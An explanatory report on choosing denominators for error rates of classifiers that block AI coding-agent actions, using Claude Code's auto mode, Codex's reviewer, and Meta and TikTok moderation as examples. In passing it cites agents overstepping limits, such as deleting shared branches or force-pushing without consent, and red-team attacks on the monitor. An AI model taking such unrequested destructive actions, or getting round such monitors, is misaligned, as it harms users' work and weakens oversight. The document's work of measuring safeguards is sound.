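# Choosing the denominator for error rates of classifiers that block actions

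## What a blocking classifier decides and how its errors are counted

A guardrail classifier is an automated check that decides whether to allow or block an action or request before it goes ahead. Companies use these classifiers to screen users' requests to chatbots and to check the actions of AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out tasks by issuing commands to other software. A classifier can err by blocking something harmless or by allowing something harmful. Evaluations usually report each kind of error as a percentage. For a classifier that blocks actions, there are several possible denominators, and the same number of errors can give very different percentages depending on which one the evaluation uses.

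### A command checked before it runs

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a developer's machine. It originally asked the user to approve most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of those prompts. Over time, many stopped paying close attention to what they were approving. Auto mode gives the approval decision to a classifier, which is a language model. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in this mode.

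In one case that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a code base). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. In auto mode, the classifier receives that command before it runs, along with the user's messages and the agent's earlier commands. Claude Code removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve the command. It also removes the results of earlier commands, where an attacker might have planted instructions. A first pass produces only a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the command, a second pass reasons through the same input and makes the final decision. The two passes count as one decision. Anthropic wants this command blocked because the request was vague,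 the deletion would be hard to undo, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

When the classifier blocks a command, the agent can usually keep working. It receives the denial with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. The user sees a notification and, as Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains, can open a list of recent denials and retry one with manual approval. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. When there was no user to ask, such as when a script had started the agent, Claude Code ended the run at that threshold in March 2026. By September, it skipped the blocked action and let the agent continue.

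Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar check. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a separate reviewer agent that approves or denies requests to step outside the sandbox, the restricted area in which Codex normally works. After a denial, the main agent must find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user. Codex interrupts a turn after three denials in a row or ten within that turn's last fifty reviews. The user can approve one retry of the exact action, but the reviewer checks it again and can still deny it.

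In both products, an action may also fail to run because the check returned no verdict. OpenAI reports timeouts separately from denials, and Claude Code denies an action when it cannot parse the classifier's response. The classifier has not judged these actions dangerous, so the counts below include only actions that received a verdict.

### The four outcomes

To count errors, an evaluator needs the classifier's verdict on each action and a label for what the verdict should have been. Under a stated labelling rule, an action is dangerous if the classifier should block it and benign if the classifier should allow it.

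The same command can be dangerous in one session and benign in another, so the label applies to the action in its context rather than to the command's text. For example, force-pushing overwrites the history of a branch on the server. Under the rules in Anthropic's configuration reference for auto mode, a request to "clean up the repo" does not authorize a force-push, but a request to "force-push this branch" does.

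Two possible labels and two possible verdicts give four outcomes:

| | Blocked | Allowed | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous action** | Correct block (true positive, TP) | Miss (false negative, FN) | All dangerous actions, TP + FN |
| **Benign action** | False block (false positive, FP) | Correct allow (true negative, TN) | All benign actions, FP + TN |
| **Column total** | All blocks, TP + FP | All allows, FN + TN | All counted actions |

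In statistical terms such as "false positive", "positive" means that the verdict was "block", not that the action was approved, just as a positive medical test means that a disease was found.

Blocking the branch deletion described above is a correct block. Allowing an agent to install a package that the project already declares as a dependency is a correct allow, because the installation is benign. According to Anthropic, a common false block occurs when developers push code to their own organization's repositories before anyone has told the classifier that those repositories are trusted. An example of a miss is a force-push that the classifier allows because it takes the user's request to "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) as consent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the dangerous operation but wrongly concluded that the user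 had agreed to it.

### A running example

Suppose that a coding agent attempts 100,000 benign actions and 100 dangerous ones, and that a guardrail classifier rules on all of them with these results:

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous** | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| **Benign** | 400 | 99,600 | 100,000 |
| **Total** | 483 | 99,617 | 100,100 |

The example is hypothetical, but its 400 false blocks and 17 misses match published error rates. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that the full auto mode classifier blocked 0.4% of benign actions and let through 17% of dangerous ones. Anthropic measured these rates on separate datasets, one of ordinary tool calls and one of known dangerous actions, so they do not show how common dangerous actions are in everyday use. The example's ratio of one dangerous action to a thousand benign ones is an assumption. The published rates also describe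 an early version of the product, when the classifier ran on Sonnet 4.6. By September 2026 Anthropic listed Sonnet 5 as the default.

### The rates

Every rate in common use comes from dividing one part of the table by another.

| Rate | Formula | In words | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / all | Share of all counted actions that are dangerous | 100 / 100,100 = 0.10% |
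| Block rate | (TP + FP) / all | Share of all counted actions that the classifier blocks, rightly or wrongly | 483 / 100,100 = 0.48% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of benign actions that the classifier blocks | 400 / 100,000 = 0.4% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN / (FN + TP) | Share of dangerous actions that the classifier allows | 17 / 100 = 17% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN), or 1 − FNR | Share of dangerous actions that the classifier blocks | 83 / 100 = 83% |
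| False discovery proportion (FDP) | FP / (FP + TP) | Share of blocks that fall on benign actions | 400 / 483 = 82.8% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP), or 1 − FDP | Share of blocks that fall on dangerous actions | 83 / 483 = 17.2% |
| False omission rate | FN / (FN + TN) | Share of allowed actions that are dangerous | 17 / 99,617 = 0.017% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | Share of all counted actions on which the verdict matches the label | 99,683 / 100,100 = 99.58% |

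The false positive rate and the false negative rate each divide by a row total, the number of actions with a given true label. Those totals depend on what the agent attempted and on the labelling rule. For a fixed set of labelled actions, they stay at 100,000 and 100 whatever the classifier decides. The false discovery proportion and the false omission rate each divide by a column total, the number of actions for which the classifier made a given decision, so changing those decisions changes the denominator as well as the numerator. Rates that divide by a column total are called precision-style error rates.

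The false positive rate estimates P(blocked | benign), the chance that the classifier blocks an action given that the action is benign. The false discovery proportion estimates P(benign | blocked), the chance that an action is benign given that the classifier blocked it. The two are easy to confuse. A false positive rate of 0.4% means that 99.6% of benign actions go through (99,600 of 100,000), but it can be misread as meaning that 99.6% of blocks are right. The share of blocks that are right is the precision, which is 17.2% here.

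The miss rate also depends on the denominator. The 17 misses are 17% of the dangerous actions but 0.017% of the allowed ones. The first rate is about a thousand times the second because there are nearly a thousand times as many allowed actions as dangerous ones.

The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of the false discovery proportion (FDP), the average it would approach over many samples. Another 100,100 actions of the same kind would probably produce slightly different counts, perhaps 385 false blocks and 86 correct ones, and so a slightly different proportion. The 82.8% in the example comes from one set of decisions, so it is an FDP. Many machine-learning references don't distinguish the two and write "FDR" for the ratio in a single table.

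Other names vary more confusingly. To compare auto mode with human review, Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic calls auto mode's result its "block rate", but under the definitions above it is recall. The two are equal on this test set because all 1,053 counted commands were dangerous. On ordinary traffic they differ. The classifier in the running example has a recall of 83% and a block rate of 0.48%, so a reader who thought a published "block rate" of 89% described everyday use would expect the agent to be almost unable to work.

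### Why accuracy misleads here

An accuracy of 99.58% is lower than that of a classifier that never blocks anything. Such a classifier would classify all 100,000 benign actions correctly and misclassify all 100 dangerous ones, so its accuracy would be 100,000 / 100,100, or 99.90%.

Compared with never blocking, a classifier changes the outcome only for the actions it blocks. Each correct block removes one error and each false block adds one, so a classifier is more accurate than never blocking only if its correct blocks outnumber its false blocks. In the example, it makes 83 correct blocks and 400 false ones, which raises the total number of errors from 100 to 417.

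A more cautious classifier makes the problem clearer. Anthropic also published figures for the first pass of auto mode on its own, which blocked 8.5% of benign actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. In the running example, that gives 8,500 false blocks and about 7 misses, for an accuracy of 91.5%. Ranked by accuracy, the never-blocking rule comes first, the full classifier second and the first pass last. The order is reversed when they are ranked by how many dangerous actions they stop, since the first pass stops about 93, the full classifier about 83 and the never-blocking rule none.

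Ranking classifiers by how many dangerous actions they stop would be no fairer overall, since one that blocked everything would win. Accuracy is misleading because it gives a false block and a miss the same weight, and because almost all of the cases are benign. In a coding agent, the two errors are seldom equally harmful. A false block in auto mode typically leads to a single retry, according to Anthropic, whereas a miss may let the agent delete other people's work from a shared server. On a test set with equal numbers of benign and dangerous actions, the same classifier would score 91.3% and the never-blocking rule 50%, so accuracy would at least show a difference between them that it hides when dangerous actions are rare.

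The separate error rates do reveal the never-blocking rule's failure. Its false positive rate is 0%, but its false negative rate is 100%. Its false discovery proportion is undefined because there are no blocks to divide by, though statisticians often set it to zero by convention. We can leave accuracy aside from here on.

The classifier in the example blocked 400 benign actions by mistake, and its error rate can be correctly reported in two ways. Those false blocks are 0.4% of the 100,000 benign actions and 82.8% of the 483 blocks.

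## Choosing between a rate over benign actions and a rate over blocks

Which of the two figures to report depends on who will use it. A developer deciding whether to leave auto mode on needs the false positive rate (FPR), the share of benign actions that are blocked. At an FPR of 0.4%, a task with 500 benign actions would have two false blocks on average. An administrator reading a log of denials, or a team handling appeals, has to judge whether a given block was correct. They need the false discovery proportion (FDP), the share of blocks that were mistakes, which is about five in six in the running example. A security team concerned about dangerous actions that get through needs the false negative rate (FNR).

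### The case for and against each rate

The FPR is suited to comparing two classifiers, or two versions of one, because it depends only on benign actions. If attacks on an agent double while its ordinary work stays the same, the FPR does not change. You can also multiply the FPR by the number of benign actions in a day to estimate how many of them the classifier will block.

However, the FPR doesn't measure how likely a block is to be correct. In the example, false blocks outnumber correct blocks by almost five to one even though the FPR is only 0.4%. An administrator who suspended an agent because of a single block would usually be responding to a false block.

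The FDP matters most to people who have to follow up on each block. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, made this case for laboratories that screen chemicals as possible drugs, because too many false leads would burden the confirmatory work. A team that reviewed all 483 blocks in the example would spend most of its time on 400 harmless actions. A high FDP might also teach people to disregard blocks, although the evidence from weather warnings is disputed. Barnes and colleagues (2007), in *False alarms and close calls*, questioned the common belief that false alarms make the public less willing to respond, while other researchers have linked more false alarms to more tornado deaths.

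The FDP can change even when the classifier does not. Suppose that attackers raise the number of dangerous actions in the example from 100 to 1,000, and that the classifier still blocks 83% of them. It now makes 830 correct blocks and the same 400 false ones, so the FDP falls from 83% to 33%, even though misses rise from 17 to 170. If the developer instead improves the agent until it attempts only ten dangerous actions, the FDP rises to 98%. A manager who judged the classifier by its FDP would wrongly conclude that it had improved in the first case and worsened in the second.

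Of the three rates, only the FNR measures how often the classifier misses the harmful actions it is meant to block. But blocking more actions can lower it. The Developmental Testbed Center's *High-Resolution Hurricane Test*, a guide to scoring weather forecasts, warns that forecasters can artificially raise the probability of detection, their name for recall, by predicting the event more often. It recommends reading that probability together with a measure of false alarms.

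In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that a tester had approved, and the testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. These counts are strong evidence about misses on those commands, but they can't show how much harmless work auto mode or the testers would have stopped.

The FNR also depends heavily on which dangerous actions the evaluator chooses. The 17% in the example comes from cases in which a real agent went beyond what its user wanted. On synthetic attempts to send data outside the company, Anthropic measured 5.7% for the same classifier. Later, the AI safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode with synthetic examples. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and the FNR on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that the 7% does not describe real traffic. It published no new FPR with this result,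 so readers can't tell whether the change also increased false blocks.

A count of blocks that haven't been labeled as correct or mistaken can't replace any of these rates. Anthropic reports that at the payroll software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a denial, and calls this "evidence it's doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". The figure shows that the classifier blocked actions, but it would be the same whether every denial was correct or every one was a mistake.

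### The false discovery proportion and its expected value

The statistics behind the FDP come from research in which scientists test many hypotheses at once. In each test, the null hypothesis is that there is no effect, and rejecting it counts as a discovery. Let R be the number of discoveries and V the number of those that are false. Benjamini and Hochberg took the ratio V/R, set it to zero when R is zero, and defined the false discovery rate (FDR) as its expected value. A compact way to write this is:

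FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)]

The maximum in the denominator only prevents division by zero. With no discoveries, none can be false, so the fraction is 0/1. For a guardrail classifier, a block counts as a discovery, so in the running example R is 483 and V is 400.

Benjamini and Hochberg worked with the expected value because no testing procedure can guarantee a low proportion every time. If every null hypothesis is true, a single rejection makes V/R equal to 1. Likewise, if an agent attempts nothing dangerous all day, even one block gives an FDP of 100%, however good the classifier is. A procedure can at best keep the average proportion over many repetitions below a chosen level. Storey (2003) points out in *The Positive False Discovery Rate* that holding the FDR to 10% does not ensure that at most 10% of the discoveries in a given data set are false.

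An evaluator of a guardrail classifier can examine the blocks and label them, whereas these scientists never learn which of their discoveries were false. Labeling gives an FDP for those particular blocks that is as reliable as the labels. A claim about next month's blocks concerns an expected value, and it also assumes that next month's actions will resemble this month's.

The choice of zero for a sample without blocks looks like a technicality, but it can change the result a great deal. Storey objected to it on the grounds that researchers have no interest in cases where nothing is significant. He proposed the positive false discovery rate (pFDR), which is the expected value of V/R given that there is at least one discovery. The two are related by:

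FDR = pFDR × P(R > 0)

If a procedure holds the FDR to 10% but produces a discovery only half the time, Storey's rate may be as high as 20%. Storey cites a published genetics study whose results could be misread by taking the limit on the FDR as a limit on his rate.

The same thing can happen with an agent's sessions. Suppose the actions in the running example come in sessions of 100, with the same mix of actions and independent verdicts. About 38% of sessions would contain a block, and within those sessions an average of 83% of blocks would be wrong. An evaluator who computed an FDP for each session, counting sessions without blocks as zero, and averaged the results would report 32%. That is a correct FDR for a session of 100 actions, but it would badly mislead a reviewer who wanted to know whether to believe a block.

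Storey's version fits the reviewer's question. Storey showed that if the tests are identical and independent, the pFDR equals the probability that the null hypothesis is true given that the test rejected it. For a classifier this is P(benign | blocked), which does not depend on the number of actions in the sample. Benjamini and Hochberg had considered this version but decided against it because it is always 1 when every null hypothesis is true, so no procedure can hold it below a level chosen in advance. This is a serious drawback when designing a test, but it matters much less when measuring the errors of a classifier whose settings are already fixed.

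An evaluator can avoid the problem by dividing the total number of false blocks across all sessions by the total number of blocks. If the evaluator expects hundreds of blocks, the chance of having none is negligible, and the two conventions give nearly the same result. For a small sample with no blocks, "no blocks in 200 actions" is more informative than "FDP: 0%", which looks like a perfect record.

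### One name for two different rates

Many people use "false positive rate" for the share of alerts that are wrong, which is the FDP. This is common in security operations, where analysts investigate alerts and seldom count harmless events that raised no alert. A security team that investigated the 483 blocks in the example might well report a "false positive rate" of 83%, while the classifier's developer would publish 0.4%. Both figures are correct, but a customer comparing them would think one was badly wrong. Anthropic avoids the ambiguity by stating the denominator of its FPR.

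Weather forecasters have struggled with the same problem for decades. They distinguish two measures, both abbreviated FAR. The false alarm rate, which corresponds to the FPR, divides false alarms by the number of times the event did not happen. The false alarm ratio, which corresponds to the FDP, divides them by the number of times the event was forecast.

The two rates can differ widely for the same errors. *Finley Tornados*, a page from the Centre for Australian Weather and Climate Research (CAWCR), gives the counts for tornado forecasts that Finley made in 1884. He predicted a tornado 100 times and was wrong 72 times, a false alarm ratio of 72%. There were 2,752 occasions without a tornado, so the same 72 errors give a false alarm rate of 2.6%.

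In their 2007 article on tornado warnings, Barnes and colleagues gave the national "false alarm rate" for 2003 as 0.76, meaning that only about one warning in four was followed by a tornado. That figure is a false alarm ratio, and they corrected the term in a *Corrigendum* (2009). They also found that, of 26 articles in American Meteorological Society journals from 2001 to 2007 that used either term, 10 (38%) used them inconsistently with the accepted definitions. The confusion continued after the correction. Win (2021), in *History for FAR and POFD*, relayed a request from users of forecast-verification software who could not agree whether the "FAR" on their own plot was the rate or the ratio.

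Barnes and colleagues recommended replacing the two terms with "probability of false detection" and "probability of false alarm". Newcomers might not find these any easier to tell apart. Their other recommendation, that authors state how they calculated each figure, seems more useful, because readers can understand "400 of 483 blocks" without an agreed vocabulary.

### Meta's removals under both denominators

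Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has published figures for both denominators. In January 2025 it announced that it would remove less content, partly because it had been making too many mistakes. In December 2024 it had removed millions of items a day. These were less than 1% of the content produced each day, but Meta thought that one to two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) repeated the estimate.

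If 10% to 20% of removals were mistakes and Meta removed less than 1% of content, it wrongly removed less than 0.1% to 0.2% of all content. Someone about to post therefore faced a chance of less than one or two in a thousand that Meta would wrongly remove the post. Once Meta had removed a post, the chance that the removal was a mistake was between one in ten and one in five. The share of all content wrongly removed is close to the FPR if most content is benign, but the two differ because the share's denominator also includes content that broke the rules.

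Meta's next announcements covered only mistakes. It said that it had halved enforcement mistakes in the United States between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction since the start of the effort at more than 75%. Fewer mistakes benefit people who post, but they don't show that a given removal was more likely to be correct, because Meta was also removing much less. According to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million between the end of 2024 and the start of 2025. If mistakes and removals both fall by half, the FDP doesn't change. The spam figures aren't limited to the United States, so they can't show whether that happened.

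Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the company's first global figures for precision, the share of removals that are correct. Precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so the FDP was below 10% and 13%, respectively. Mistaken removals were again less than 0.1% of all content. Few readers would guess from that percentage that there were about 53 million mistaken removals in three months. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, reported the underlying counts as more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram.

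Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) described the rate of mistakes in the last quarter of 2025 as consistent, except for a very brief period when a bug more than doubled the number of false positives. If one removal in ten is normally wrong, doubling the false removals while the correct ones stay the same raises the FDP from 10% to 18%, but the mistakes would still be below 0.2% of all content. The latest figures, in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), put precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026.

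Even a company that publishes a definition of its metric can describe the metric wrongly. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company reviews a sample of the content it has acted on and estimates what share truly broke the rules. But its worked example describes a precision of 98% to 99% as 9,800 to 9,900 of every 10,000 items being "incorrectly identified as violating". "Incorrectly" should be "correctly", as it is further down the same page.

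allAfrica's *TikTok Removes Over 800,000 Videos in Kenya for Platform Violations* (2026) reports that TikTok removed 184.0 million videos worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, about 0.5% of uploads, and reinstated 8.8 million after further review. The reinstated videos are 4.8% of removals and about 0.02% of uploads. These figures don't show that TikTok is more accurate than Meta, because TikTok counts only the mistakes that its own reviews found and reversed, while Meta estimates its figure by sampling.

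Comparative claims are harder to interpret when they come without a denominator. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences*, a bdnews24 report (2026) based on The Guardian's coverage, relays a Meta spokesperson's statement that newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans while catching 10% more violations. The 13% could refer to the number of wrongful removals, to the share of removals that are wrong, or to all errors including misses. Suppose human moderators make 90 correct removals and 10 wrong ones. On the first reading, the AI makes 99 correct removals and 8.7 wrong ones, for an FDP of 8.1%. On the second, the FDP is 8.7%. On the third, the FDP can't be determined without knowing how many violations the humans missed.

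### Whether a classifier is useful when most of its blocks are wrong

An FDP of 83% seems to invite the conclusion that the classifier is useless. That would follow if a false block did as much harm as a miss. To compare the two, an evaluator can attach a cost to each:

expected cost per action = (1 − base rate) × FPR × cost of a false block + base rate × FNR × cost of a miss

Over the 100,100 actions in the example, the classifier wrongly blocks 400 benign actions and misses 17 dangerous ones. Without it, all 100 dangerous actions would go through. It therefore prevents 83 dangerous actions and adds 400 false blocks, so it is worth using if a miss does more than 400 / 83, or about 4.8, times as much harm as a false block.

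This break-even ratio equals FDP / (1 − FDP), so a reader can calculate it from the FDP alone. At an FDP of 50% the ratio is 1, at 90% it is 9, and at 99% it is 99. Meta's 9% on Facebook gives about 0.1, so its removals are worthwhile even if wrongly removing a post does nearly ten times as much harm as leaving up one that breaks the rules. The FDP therefore helps in deciding whether to run a classifier, but only alongside a judgment of how much harm each kind of error does.

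For a coding agent, the threshold of 4.8 is probably easy to meet, since a false block usually leads only to a retry. Anthropic describes one action that auto mode stopped inside the company, an attempt to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs), with queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Preventing that justifies far more than five retries. But Anthropic chose the example, and the cost in the formula is an average over everything labelled dangerous under the rule, including actions that would have done little damage. Among sampled sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline flagged in May and June 2026, only 2.4% of those in auto mode contained unrequested harm as serious as deleting rows from a production database.

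The break-even ratio also compares the classifier only with having none. The choice is often between two classifiers, and then the comparison has to be with the alternative. The table adds the first pass of auto mode on its own (8,500 false blocks and 6.6 misses) and gives the total cost of each option, counting one false block as one unit:

| | A miss costs 2 false blocks | A miss costs 100 | A miss costs 1,000 |
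|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 200 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Full classifier | 434 | 2,100 | 17,400 |
| First pass only | 8,513 | 9,160 | 15,100 |

If a miss is as bad as 100 false blocks, the first pass alone is slightly better than no classifier, but its errors do more than four times as much total harm as the full classifier's. Using the first pass alone instead of the full classifier adds 8,100 false blocks and prevents about 10 more dangerous actions, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is worse than about 780 false blocks. Manual approval is another alternative, but it takes time and attention. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for users who had switched off permission checks, and "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approve every action.

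The harm from a false block depends on what the product does next. Anthropic notes that a 0.4% FPR would be a serious usability problem if every false positive ended the session. Only about one in seven tasks with 500 benign actions would then finish, assuming independent errors. The FPR, the FDP and the break-even ratio of 4.8 would not change, but each false block could waste hours of work instead of causing a retry.

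## How the share of dangerous actions changes each rate

A classifier with the running example's FPR and recall is wrong in about a third of its blocks at a company where 1% of an agent's actions are dangerous. At a company where 0.01% are dangerous, the FPR and recall stay the same, but 98% of the blocks are wrong because the base rate is lower.

### Converting the FPR into the FDP

Let p be the base rate and N the number of actions. Then p × N actions are dangerous and (1 − p) × N are benign, and the classifier blocks a share of each group:

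false blocks = (1 − p) × N × FPR

correct blocks = p × N × recall

The FDP divides the false blocks by the sum of the two. N appears in every term, so it cancels:

FDP = (1 − p) × FPR / ((1 − p) × FPR + p × recall)

This is Bayes' theorem, which here turns P(blocked | benign) into P(benign | blocked). If the FPR, recall and base rate all come from one set of labelled actions, the formula gives the exact FDP for that set. For future actions, it gives the approximate FDP to expect in a large sample.

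With an FPR of 0.4% and a recall of 83%, every 100,000 actions produce these results:

| Base rate | False blocks | Correct blocks | FDP | Block rate | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 41,500 | 0.5% | 41.7% | 14.6% |
| 10% | 360 | 8,300 | 4.2% | 8.7% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 396 | 830 | 32% | 1.2% | 0.17% |
| 0.1% | 400 | 83 | 83% | 0.48% | 0.017% |
| 0.01% | 400 | 8 | 98% | 0.41% | 0.0017% |

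Below a base rate of 10%, the number of false blocks hardly changes because nearly all actions are benign. The number of correct blocks falls tenfold from each row to the next, so the FDP rises. The block rate falls towards the FPR of 0.4% but can't go below it.

The false omission rate, the share of allowed actions that are dangerous, moves in the opposite direction and can look better than it should. At a base rate of 0.1%, about 0.02% of the actions that the classifier allows are dangerous, but the share would be only 0.1% without any classifier.

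Dividing false blocks by correct blocks gives a simpler version of the formula:

false blocks per correct block = (benign actions per dangerous action) × (FPR / recall)

The first factor describes the traffic and the second describes the classifier. In the running example they are 1,000 and 0.0048, and their product is 4.8 false blocks per correct block, the break-even ratio used above.

An evaluator can also start from the highest acceptable FDP, T, and work back to the FPR that the classifier needs:

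FPR ≤ recall × p / (1 − p) × T / (1 − T)

If at most half of the blocks may be wrong, the last factor is 1. At a base rate of 0.1% and a recall of 83%, the FPR must then be at most about 0.083%, roughly a fifth of its current value. If at most a tenth of the blocks may be wrong, the FPR must be below 0.01%, or one benign action in ten thousand.

Better recall would lower the FDP only slightly. A classifier that caught every dangerous action and kept the FPR of 0.4% would still have an FDP of 80%, compared with 83% now. Halving the FPR at the current recall would lower the FDP to 71%. Recall can rise by only 17 points, while the FPR can in principle fall a hundredfold.

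### The base-rate fallacy

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging how likely an alarm is to be correct from the detector's error rates alone, ignoring how rare the event is. Axelsson (2000) gave the classic statement of the problem for computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He introduced it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 99 of the 100 sick ones test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy ones, so someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

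Axelsson then imagined a small computer network with a few dozen users, which might produce a million log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. If a detector caught every intrusion and had an FPR of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms would be real. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real. At the lower FPR, reducing the detection rate from 100% to 70% lowered the share of real alarms only to 58%. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such a detector's usefulness more than the ability to recognize attacks does. He recommended judging false alarms against the number of intrusions one expects to detect, not the number of false alarms that could occur. In this report's terms, he argued for the FDP over the FPR.

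When he compared published detectors with his requirement, several had false alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high. That result depends on how often intrusions occur, for which he had no good data, and on his limit of 50% false alarms. He based the limit on research about operators of power stations, mills and ships because nobody had run the experiment with security staff. The limit also depends on a person investigating each alarm. A coding agent that retries after a false block can tolerate a much higher FDP, so his arithmetic applies to guardrail classifiers more directly than his threshold does.

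*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma that rare events create for people who do have to respond: acting on every signal is costly, but ignoring the signals makes the system useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond. A guardrail classifier has to allow or block a command before it runs, but an administrator considering a further step, such as suspending the agent, can often wait.

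### Why precision from a balanced test set doesn't carry over

Evaluators often test a classifier on equal numbers of dangerous and benign cases. *Agentic-ZTA* (Roy, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) tests a system in which several language-model agents decide whether to allow or deny requests for access to a simulated military network. The test used 160 synthetic requests, 80 that the system should deny and 80 that it should allow, and the paper reports a precision of 93.9%. The system wrongly allowed 3 of the 80 dangerous requests (3.75%) and wrongly denied 5 of the 80 benign ones (6.25%).

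Now suppose the system receives 10,000 requests, of which 1% are dangerous. It denies about 96 of the 100 dangerous requests and about 619 of the 9,900 benign ones. Precision falls from 93.9% to about 13.5%. The error rates are the same as before, but each dangerous request now comes with 99 benign ones instead of one. If only 0.1% of requests were dangerous, precision would be 1.5%.

The published table of outcomes appears to contain a mistake. It lists 75 correct denials, 3 misses, 5 false denials and 77 correct approvals, so its rows add up to 78 and 82 instead of 80 and 80. Swapping the 75 and the 77 makes both rows add up to 80 and reproduces the stated precision (77 / 82) and recall (77 / 80). The plotted FPR of 0.061 matches the table as printed (5 / 82), so most likely someone swapped the two cells and then calculated the plotted point from the swapped table. The effect is small here,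 since at a base rate of 1% the printed cells give a precision of 13.7% and the corrected cells give 13.5%. Adding up the rows is still worthwhile with any published table of outcomes, because the row totals are the denominators of the FPR and recall.

A test set can reasonably contain a far higher share of dangerous cases than real traffic does, because matching real traffic can require a lot of labelling. For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, a realistic test set would need about 10,000 labelled healthy people for each patient. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) describes the usual procedure, which is to keep every example of the rare class and discard most of the common one. Calculating precision directly from the reduced set is a mistake, because it makes the classifier look better than it is.

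### Reweighting the results

*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) recommends measuring the FPR and recall on whatever test set gives the most reliable estimates, then using the formula above to calculate precision at the base rate of interest. Estimating a low base rate is a separate problem, but the calculation needs only a plausible value or range.

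Some people may find it easier to reweight the counts. The access-control test had equal numbers of benign and dangerous requests. At a base rate of 1%, there are 99 benign requests for each dangerous one, so each benign test case counts 99 times. The 5 false denials become 495, the 77 correct denials stay at 77, and precision is 77 / 572, or 13.5% again. If the test set isn't balanced, the weight is the ratio of benign to dangerous actions in deployment divided by the same ratio in the test set.

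Brabec and colleagues argue against discarding cases to match the test set's base rate to deployment, because it wastes data. Suppose an evaluator has 100,000 benign actions and 1,000 dangerous ones. To match a base rate of 0.1%, the evaluator would have to discard 900 of the dangerous actions, and the estimate of recall would then have about three times as much sampling error. Discarding them is unnecessary because the formula already adjusts for the base rate.

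Any error in the FPR carries over to the reweighted FDP. If the true FPR in the running example were 0.2% or 0.8% instead of 0.4%, the FDP would be 71% or 91%. A test set for a classifier with a low FPR therefore needs a great many benign cases, even though they are less interesting to collect.

Because base rates differ between deployments, Brabec and colleagues suggest plotting precision against the base rate on a logarithmic scale, so that readers can find the precision at their own base rate. A short table like the one above serves the same purpose.

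### When the FPR and recall change too

The conversion assumes that only the proportions of benign and dangerous actions change, while the mix within each group stays the same. This is a strong assumption for a coding agent. Suppose that 98,000 of the 100,000 benign actions in the running example are routine, such as reading files and running tests, and that the classifier blocks 0.1% of them. The other 2,000 are pushes and deletions that the user asked for, and the classifier blocks 15.1% of those. It then makes 98 + 302 = 400 false blocks, for an FPR of 0.4%. On a team whose agents do more release work, such pushes and deletions might account for 10,000 of the 100,000 benign actions. The same classifier would then make 90 + 1,510 = 1,600 false blocks, for an FPR of 1.6%.

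Recall likewise depends on the mix of dangerous actions. If all 100 dangerous actions resembled Anthropic's synthetic attempts to send data outside the company, the classifier would miss about 6 of them instead of 17.

Error rates measured on synthetic benign cases are especially suspect. All 80 benign requests in the test by Roy and colleagues had valid certificates, verified logins, up-to-date software and a single open session. A simple program that applied the same access policies as fixed rules made no errors on the 160 requests. Real users open two sessions at once and forget to install patches, so the measured 6.25% is a poor guide to how often the system would turn them away. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the system on a live network.

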